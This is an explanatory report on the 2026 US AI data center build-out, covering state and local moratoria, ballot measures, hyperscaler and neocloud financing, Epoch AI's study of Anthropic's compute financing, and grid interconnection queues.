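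Federal control over AI models could also affect how much a data center earns. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At $2.40 an hour per chip, leaving a gigawatt of H100s idle for those 19 days would cost about $830 million, though a company could use most of the chips for other models. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could reduce demand for training computers, but a predictable approval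 process might worry investors less than another sudden withdrawal.

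## State and local limits on data centers

The permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026 mostly changes how federal agencies work. States, counties and cities control most of the other approvals a data center needs, and many of those became harder to get in 2026. Texas and New York each stopped issuing some permits, and voters in dozens of communities backed limits on new projects. Several governors-elect have promised further pauses, but these are not yet law.

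### How governments can stop or slow a project

Developers often choose farmland and must ask a county or city to rezone it. Officials can refuse, attach conditions or stop taking applications. The board of Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia market, voted in September to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD. A refusal ends a project at that site, but the developer has usually spent little by then and can try another town.

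On-site gas plants and backup diesel generators need state air permits, and large construction sites need permits for stormwater runoff. Without these permits, a developer can't legally build, even with the right zoning and a power contract.

Grid operators and utilities decide when a finished site can start drawing power. A halt at this stage can be very expensive, because the building may already be full of chips. At $2.40 an hour per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would lose about $525 million of computing during a three-month halt.

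State lawmakers control tax exemptions, which affect a project's cost but not its right to go ahead. In 2015, Texas created a 20-year exemption from sales and use tax for large data centers (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). At the state's 6.25% rate, the exemption saves about $219 million on $3.5 billion of chips and servers, and the owner saves again when replacing them. A year's delay at the same site costs $1.4–2.1 billion, so losing the exemption on the first set of equipment would cost about as much as opening five to eight weeks late.

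### Opponents' reasons and developers' answers

Electricity bills are a central complaint about data centers. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who already had to make hard choices and feared that their bills would keep rising. The complaint has some basis, because Ohio is in the PJM grid region, where data centers account for a good part of the recent rise in capacity costs. People also object to noise, pollution, water use and officials who keep projects secret.

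Texas's newly elected agriculture commissioner told the Associated Press that ranchers in the state worry most about water. Li and Li write in *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents* that opponents also say data centers bring too few jobs and too little tax revenue to justify the incentives.

Distrust of AI and the companies behind it also contributes to opposition to data centers. An Ohio organizer told WVXU that the local votes showed residents could "beat big tech." The Associated Press found that about three-quarters of voters oppose a new data center in their own community, but only about a quarter called AI data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, far fewer than said the cost of living was highly important. In New York, just 2% of likely voters named data centers as their main concern in the governor's race, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul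 once resisted a data center pause* (2026). These polls don't support the description of the midterms, by an investment strategist quoted by Li and Li, as more of a referendum on AI than on Trump.

Developers respond to opposition mainly by citing investment and tax revenue. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put data center investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that communities with moratoria could miss out on taxes and payments from technology companies.

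Some companies are also changing how they deal with communities. Amazon and Google have begun to drop the nondisclosure agreements that kept projects secret, and some developers offer credits on household electricity bills, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis. On November 5, two days after the elections, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds. It asked federal, state and local policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds" that would protect residents and share the benefits of AI infrastructure.

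Developers have good reason to prefer strict rules to a pause. They can meet strict rules by paying for a grid upgrade or choosing a cooling system that uses less water. But they can't get approval during a pause however much they spend, and they may not know when the pause will end. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, supported New York's pause over a stricter bill from the legislature.

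### Texas's two pauses

Governor Greg Abbott signed the 2015 tax exemption and in November 2025 still called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By June 2026, while running for reelection, he wanted to end the exemption. On August 3, he directed ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit all data centers seeking a grid connection. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), they had to finish the audit before any data center project could move forward.

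The pause that followed was narrower. ERCOT stopped its first batch study of large loads and stopped letting data centers of 75 MW or more start drawing power. It said it had no authority to delay smaller ones, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The pause also did not apply to sites with their own power plants and no grid connection, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

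Abbott closed much of this gap on September 21 by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centers, including their on-site gas plants, until ERCOT finished its audit. The order had no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits were still approved until TCEQ suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

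Abbott lost to Democrat Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data center project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Stargate's Shackelford County site got its gas engine permit the same month.

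The grid pause apparently continues. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by December 10, and state commissioners were due to discuss it on December 17. By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers might be worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county.

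The pause affects much less construction than the size of ERCOT's queue suggests. In August the queue held requests for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. When ERCOT sorted projects for its first batch study in September, it conditionally placed 66.4 GW in the top tier and excluded 302.2 GW altogether.

Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised to pause data center projects until lawmakers pass stricter rules. Right after the election, an investment adviser said Hinojosa would only have to keep Abbott's pause in place, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. Texas has since resumed issuing environmental permits, so pausing them again would require a new order. The regular legislative session ends on May 31, so a pause that began in January could last four or five months, or about seven if it continued until new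 laws took effect in late summer. TD Cowen analysts expect the restart of permits to make an early deal less likely, because Democrats will press Hinojosa to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

### New York and other states

In May 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ruled out a moratorium on data centers, but she ordered one on July 14. Under Executive Order 62, the state's environmental agency must stop reviewing permit applications for data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Applications that the agency had already declared complete can proceed, and local governments can still issue their own permits.

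The pause lasts until the state finishes a general study of data centers' environmental effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. Data centers requesting nearly 12 GW were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, though some of them may have complete applications or never need a state permit.

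New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a 20 MW threshold. Hochul had not signed or vetoed it by late November and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that she also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for very large data centers, which only the legislature can do.

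In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms told CBS she would immediately sign an executive order pausing new data center construction, then work out what else was needed to implement it. She also plans to review the state's tax incentives. Until she signs an order, developers can't tell which approvals it would cover or whether it would apply to projects already under way.

Other states have started by restricting tax breaks. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker ordered a pause in the state's data center incentives from July 1 after lawmakers failed to agree on new rules, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Ohio stopped considering new requests for its tax exemption.

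| State | Legal form | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, grid | Governor's directive, August 3 | Power for data centers of 75 MW or more; first batch study | No public sign that it has ended |
| Texas, permits | Governor's directive, September 21 | State air and water permits | Ended by November 16 |
| New York | Executive order, July 14 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more, if applications were incomplete | In force, no fixed end date |
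| New York | Bill passed in June | Sites of 20 MW or more | Not in force; awaiting governor's decision |
| Oregon | Permit freeze, extended October 9 | Air and water-discharge permits, after an earlier freeze on state land | Due to last until July 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | Campaign promise | New construction | Not in force |
| Maine | Bill | Statewide moratorium | Vetoed |

At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

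### The local ballot measures

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3 and favored limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The approved measures included five full bans, three of them in Ohio, and twelve partial bans.

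Other trackers give different totals because they count different things. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 47 measures in 12 states, including bans, rezoning votes, agreements with developers and advisory questions. Voters chose restrictions in 44 of the 45 with complete counts. *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia had counted 55 local measures by December 1, of which 52 favored limits. That total apparently covers the whole year.

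In Ohio, 80% of voters in Trenton approved a ban on data centers over 25 MW, and 87% of voters in Perry approved restrictions. Voters in places that hold such votes aren't a random sample, since organizers tend to seek a vote where opposition is already strong, but the results agree with the national polls.

The most common approach, especially in the Midwest, was a 25 MW limit, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That is enough to power about 19,000 H100s, including their cooling and other equipment, so the limit keeps out nearly any site built for training large models. Some measures last only 180 days. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

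Local bans rarely affect construction that has already started. WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned. A developer can also move to the next township, unless the state or many neighboring communities pass similar rules. Ohio campaigners are collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban large data centers statewide. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, puts the proposed limit at 25 MW. It also notes that 23 states allow citizens to start ballot measures, so an Ohio ban could encourage similar campaigns elsewhere.

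Voters can also restrict public funding for development. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure requiring a public vote before the city creates large tax districts to support development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Vantage is building a Stargate site in the city.

### National proposals and the courts

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on AI data centers in December 2025. Congress hasn't passed one, and Trump, who strongly supports the industry, would almost certainly veto it. Democrats will control both houses from January, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each.

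Federal law hasn't overridden these limits either. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws called for a federal law to replace many of them, but it told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. FERC's orders on large loads also leave siting decisions to the states. A federal law overriding zoning would go much further and would be unpopular in both Republican and Democratic states.

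Developers can challenge a pause in court, but a temporary one is fairly hard to overturn. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that building moratoria lasting 32 months in total didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A developer who already has final approvals, or has spent heavily in reliance on them, has a stronger case because many states protect such vested rights from later changes in local rules, though the requirements for acquiring them vary. The Clean Air Act also generally requires a decision on a major source of air pollution within a year of a complete application, so a long freeze on large gas plants could be open to legal challenge.

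The 2026 lawsuits that Ballotpedia describes were about whether a public vote could take place. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March that residents couldn't force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, opponents of a 600-acre campus sued the town for rejecting their petitions. A property company connected with the dispute also sued, because the town wouldn't let other petitioners withdraw theirs.

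### What the November elections changed

Democrats won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. The research project Data Center Watch looked at 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoria, according to the Associated Press. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers.

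A candidate's pledge still has to become an enforceable rule. A governor can direct state agencies, often from the first day in office, but usually can't rewrite local zoning or repeal a tax exemption without the legislature. Lawmakers who broadly agree can still fail to pass anything. Illinois's POWER Act, which would regulate data centers' energy and water use, failed in both the spring and fall sessions. Its House sponsor told reporters that "everything" remained to be settled, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Data center inaction* (2026).

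Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, first opposed a moratorium on data centers, then supported one under pressure from his opponent. After winning, he told the Associated Press that he was discussing rules on disclosure, local consent and protection from higher energy costs. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, has pledged to block projects that don't meet certain standards. That could mean a statewide pause or a list of conditions that most large developers can satisfy.

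### How much capacity is exposed

According to Li and Li, Goldman Sachs estimated after the elections that temporary halts could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity, but expected the halts to be short-lived. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of capacity was newly at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

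Barkin and colleagues expect their top 20 states to add 33.8 GW in 2027, about three-quarters of which was under construction before the elections. They expect the country to add another 62.2 GW in 2028, most of which hadn't been started. States won by candidates who wanted a pause would have contained about 30 GW of the 2028 capacity if such a candidate had won wherever one was running, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate had won every race.

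These estimates are closer than they look. Applying Goldman's 45% to the 62.2 GW gives 28 GW, almost the same as the higher SemiAnalysis figure. Orennia's 191 GW is about three times what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028, so it probably includes plans for many later years and some projects that nobody will build.

The election results were near the high end of the SemiAnalysis range. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 additions, or about 18 GW. With the 5.7 GW mainly in Ohio and Oregon, the total is about 24 GW before counting Georgia.

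All of these figures measure how much capacity is in places that might restrict it, which is different from how much will be late:

delayed capacity = capacity in paused areas × share that needs a paused approval before the pause ends

In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that local restrictions covered about 20 GW but would delay only 1.5 GW, or 7.5%. Most of the other projects had legal protection or didn't need the paused approval until later. The same share of 24 GW would be 1.8 GW. The share should be higher for 2028, because many of that year's projects have barely begun and the new pauses cover state permits as well as zoning. If half of the 24 GW needed a paused approval, 12 GW would be late.

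When Barkin and colleagues published their analysis on November 1, they considered a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. Permitting restarted two weeks later, which reduced that risk for any developer who can get a permit before Hinojosa takes office. The grid pause could still delay large sites that need ERCOT's power, and a new permit freeze would affect developers who apply too late.

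SemiAnalysis's forecast may also be too high. EPRI and Epoch AI expected the United States to have just over 50 GW of AI data centers by 2030, while SemiAnalysis expects more than that from all kinds of data centers in 2028 alone. Many projects may miss their 2028 date because they can't get chips or turbines. A six-month pause does little harm to a site that would have spent those months waiting for a turbine, as long as the developer can keep its place in the queue.

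## How the build-out is financed

A developer with a site, permits and a power supply still needs tens of billions of dollars for each gigawatt. The largest technology companies used to pay for new data centers out of profits, but in the third quarter of 2026, three of the four biggest spent more on capital projects than their businesses generated in cash. Most other developers borrow, and their interest rates depend heavily on who promises to repay the loan.

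### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that is for chips and other IT hardware, and $14 billion is for the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. A dedicated 1 GW power plant adds another 5–8% at $2,000–3,300 per kilowatt, the range for Anthropic's and OpenAI's gas projects.

Other estimates run from $25 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global (2026) gives $25–30 billion, based on costs in September 2025. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein calculated $35 billion that autumn, while Nvidia was telling investors $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably assuming later, more expensive chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, now expects up to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.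 According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, $32 billion of that would buy 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Computing doesn't necessarily get more expensive when the price of a gigawatt rises, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Epoch AI has also modeled the yearly cost of 1 GW of IT power for a hyperscaler, spreading the purchase price over the life of the equipment. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes a PUE of 1.14, average use of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity costs:

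1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

That is 7% of the total. Foxconn expects a power bill more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion, but it expects depreciation, the yearly loss of value as hardware ages, to be six times the power bill.

### Paying from profits and bonds

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The figures below come from Fitzgerald and the quarterly results of Amazon (2026) and Meta (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

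| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter |

These totals include more than AI data centers. Amazon's plan, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But Amazon's cloud business alone had $51.1 billion in capital spending in the quarter, more than its $46 billion in revenue.

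The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* describes Epoch AI's analysis of filings from these four companies and Oracle. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by 23%, so Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The forecast was close, though the four largest companies still had $62 billion of combined free cash flow over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

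Alphabet reported negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The third-quarter shortfall looks worse than it was because it includes a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine. Alphabet also raised far more than it needed to cover the gap. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares and ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

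Alphabet will need money to meet commitments it has already made. It has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations and leases that haven't started. Some of these run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta had almost $700 billion of commitments in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

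For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. The Next Web (2026) reports that forecasts compiled by Reuters in July had yearly spending at the five hyperscalers rising by $534 billion from 2025 to 2027, while their cash flow rose by about $340 billion. The $194 billion difference would use up nearly everything the four largest had left over in the year to September 2025.

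### Borrowing against chips, contracts and customers

Neoclouds don't earn enough to pay for the build-out themselves, so they borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts. Lenders consider whether the customer will keep paying and how much the chips would sell for if the customer stopped. A five-year contract with Microsoft is therefore worth much more to a neocloud than the same contract with a startup. Neoclouds also have to repay the loans quickly, while the chips are still worth something.

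The Information, a technology news site, argues that capital has become the main bottleneck for AI computing, and presents a panel of executives from the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. That may well be true for neoclouds, but the biggest buyers get much better financing terms. The rating agency Moody's said in July that heavy spending could threaten credit quality at six large companies with about $460 billion of combined direct debt. *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (The Daily Upside, 2026) reports that Moody's had little doubt about the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Oracle was in a weaker position, and another agency, S&P Global, had cut its rating to one notch above junk. A junk rating makes borrowing more expensive and prevents some funds from buying a company's bonds.

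AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can sign long leases that someone else borrows against. In effect, they commit revenue they haven't earned yet, so the leases give lenders predictable payments only if the companies keep growing fast enough to make them.

A regulated utility has a safer source of repayment. It sells bonds and shares to build a plant, and state regulators let it recover the cost from customers over decades, along with a return for investors. It can borrow fairly cheaply because most of those customers can't switch to another supplier. If a data center closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay for its share of the plant, so utilities increasingly want financial guarantees first. Developers have gone to banks for billions of dollars of these guarantees to secure power, according to The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks*.

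### Short-lived chips and long-lived power plants

About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which the company generally expects to last six years. The rest went to data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. A gas plant can run for decades, and its owner may need 20 years of income to repay the debt.

If chips last five years, a site with a 20-year power plant needs four fleets of them. At $30 billion a fleet, the data center's owner would spend $120 billion on IT hardware over the life of a plant that cost $2–3 billion. The plant's lenders are therefore relying on three future purchases that nobody has agreed to make. A 20-year power contract helps only as long as the company that signed it keeps paying.

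Different lifetimes also change the effect of interest rates. Suppose one company borrows $2 billion for a 1 GW gas plant and repays it over 20 years, and another borrows $30 billion for a fleet of chips and repays it over five. With equal yearly payments, each pays:

yearly cost = amount borrowed × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years. Raising r from 7% to 9% has these effects:

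| | 20-year gas plant | 5-year chip fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly cost at 7% | $189 million | $7.32 billion |
| Yearly cost at 9% | $219 million | $7.71 billion |
| Increase | $30 million (16%) | $396 million (5%) |

The plant's cost rises by a larger percentage because interest makes up more of the payments on a long loan. If the plant produces about 7 TWh a year, the increase is 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. That could eliminate much of a power developer's profit if it has already agreed on a price but hasn't yet borrowed the money.

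The increase for the chip fleet is 13 times as large in dollars, but the fleet's owner can probably afford it. Together, the two increases equal about ten days of rental income from a gigawatt of H100s at $2.40 per chip per hour. As with policy uncertainty, the power developer has more reason to hesitate than the AI company that wants the electricity.

How long the chips last matters far more to an AI company than the interest rate. Epoch AI's yearly cost estimate of $8.5 billion rises to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A three-year life adds more than ten times as much to the yearly cost as two extra percentage points of interest on the chips. The rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests that older chips are keeping their value for now, though a glut of new ones could change that quickly.

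### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is a case study of how Anthropic's suppliers and landlords raised money. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI searched later disclosures for debt connected with the plan and found nearly $50 billion. Lenders had agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so the case is a good test of how much they would lend against future growth.

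The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction. It buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and lenders can claim the equipment if the payments stop. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive.

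Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults and selling the equipment doesn't repay them. The promise covers only two of the three tranches, or groups of lenders.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
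| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Tranche B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. Once the vehicle has borrowed the full $24 billion, that gap amounts to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth, because A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Separate project companies borrow to build them, and the cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner site, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. That rate is fairly high despite Google's promise, and Epoch AI suspects that lenders were worried about construction delays. The five loans come to about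 $10.6 billion per gigawatt, roughly three-quarters of the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for everything except IT hardware, so the developers probably had to get the rest from other sources.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for leading AI companies. Anthropic's revenue growth supports this. If its lease payments repay the $34.5 billion in five equal yearly installments at an average interest rate of 6%, Anthropic would owe about $8.2 billion a year. That was 91% of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but only about 17% by May 2026, when annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Anthropic also has to pay for its buildings, staff and other computing, but the lease looks much safer than it did when lenders were first considering it.

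The study is weaker evidence about what lenders would do without Broadcom and Google, because only 13% of the TPU debt lacks Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028. On the first deal's terms, 20 GW would require close to $700 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees. Broadcom's exposure would fall as customers repaid the loans, but few companies could credibly guarantee anything near $580 billion.

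Epoch AI also chose one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry and published its findings in August, before share prices fell in the autumn. Its conclusion covers only the near term and might not hold if the most ambitious construction forecasts came true. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the 62.2 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect the country to add in 2028 would cost up to $2.7 trillion, as much as CSIS assumes for all US data center investment by 2030.

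### Signs of strain

The Bank of England estimated in November that hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

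The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. That total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of it will pay for chips and buildings that the companies still expect to use, so it is not a forecast of losses. But the companies made these commitments assuming that AI revenue would keep growing, and many of the payments would be hard to cancel if it didn't.

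The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." It is circular because suppliers support their own customers. Nvidia guarantees other companies' obligations in the AI supply chain, and Google backs the rent on buildings that will hold its own chips. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, a large customer of its data centers. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose both revenue and some of the value of its investment.

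The financing is opaque partly because special purpose vehicles keep debt off the balance sheets of the companies that will use the buildings. Meta, for example, has a 20% stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors will provide about $33 billion, and Meta will pay to lease the sites starting in 2028 and 2029.

In July, the Bank of England had seen little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, it thought their demand for money might be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. If so, the AI boom is making it more expensive to finance the long-lived power plants it needs. The Bank also found that some private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, were becoming more selective about data center deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global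 market risks* (2026).

Revenue is the main reason not to read these signs as an approaching collapse. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years. But AI companies' payments for computing are part of cloud revenue, so cloud growth and Anthropic's growth aren't fully independent evidence. Both depend on what people and businesses outside the industry will eventually pay for AI.

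### Falling share prices and actual cuts

AI shares fell sharply late in the year. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week before prices partly recovered. After another fall on December 4, the index was about 12% below its October record, based on the closing level in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Major share indexes had fallen much less, by about 4–6% over the three months to late November, and the effects on other markets were limited, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

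A lower share price matters most to companies that need to sell new shares, because after a 10% fall they must sell 11% more of them to raise the same amount. It doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it can make lenders nervous and give shareholders a reason to demand cuts. Still, SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt to pay for chips in the same November week that the Nasdaq lost $4 trillion, so lenders had not stopped funding large AI deals.

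Spending cuts have been small so far. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, or 3%, in October, but blamed late delivery of capacity from other companies, which is a shortage of finished data centers rather than money. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by the same amount, and Amazon and Alphabet left their plans unchanged. SoftBank's November charge for revised purchasing plans looks more like a cutback, though the Ohio project is still going ahead. OpenAI's canceled expansion in Abilene had "operational and financial issues," according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026), but the developers had already secured financing for it.

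The four companies announced these plans in October, before the worst of the share-price falls, and will normally update them with their next results in January and February. Even then, commitments like Alphabet's $924 billion of future purchases would make it hard to cut spending quickly. A lasting loss of confidence would probably reduce new leases and orders for 2028 and beyond before it reduced quarterly spending.

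## Coordination among private companies, utilities and governments

A developer that has raised the money for a gigawatt of computing capacity still depends on what rivals, utilities and several levels of government do. Their decisions often delay everyone's projects, even when each decision is sensible on its own. Requests for grid connections are the clearest example.

### Duplicate requests

A developer who needs one site has good reason to request power at several. A site with 100,000 H100s loses about $175 million of computing if it opens a month late, so even a 1% chance that an extra request will save a month is worth about $1.75 million, usually far more than the study fee. But engineers have to study the extra requests too, which lengthens the wait, and a longer wait gives developers more reason to file them. Works in Progress compares the queue to a common resource that everyone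 overuses because using it costs almost nothing.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

W = (N ÷ S) × (1 + aW)

W is the wait in years, N is the number of real projects in line, and S is the number of requests engineers can study in a year. The last term, a, is the number of extra requests each project makes for every year of expected waiting. N ÷ S is therefore the wait if each project makes only one request. Solving for W gives:

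W = (N ÷ S) ÷ [1 − a × (N ÷ S)]

If N ÷ S is 2 years and a is 0.25, the wait is 4 years, and the average project has two requests in line. If utilities started requiring deposits and a fell to 0.1, the wait would drop to 2.5 years without any new engineers. Hiring enough engineers to do 25% more studies, with a still at 0.25, would cut the wait only to about 2.7 years.

A small increase in real projects can also make the wait much longer. If N ÷ S rises from 2 years to 3, the wait grows from 2.5 years to 4.3 when a is 0.1, but from 4 years to 12 when a is 0.25. Real waits rarely get that long, because developers give up or the utility stops taking requests.

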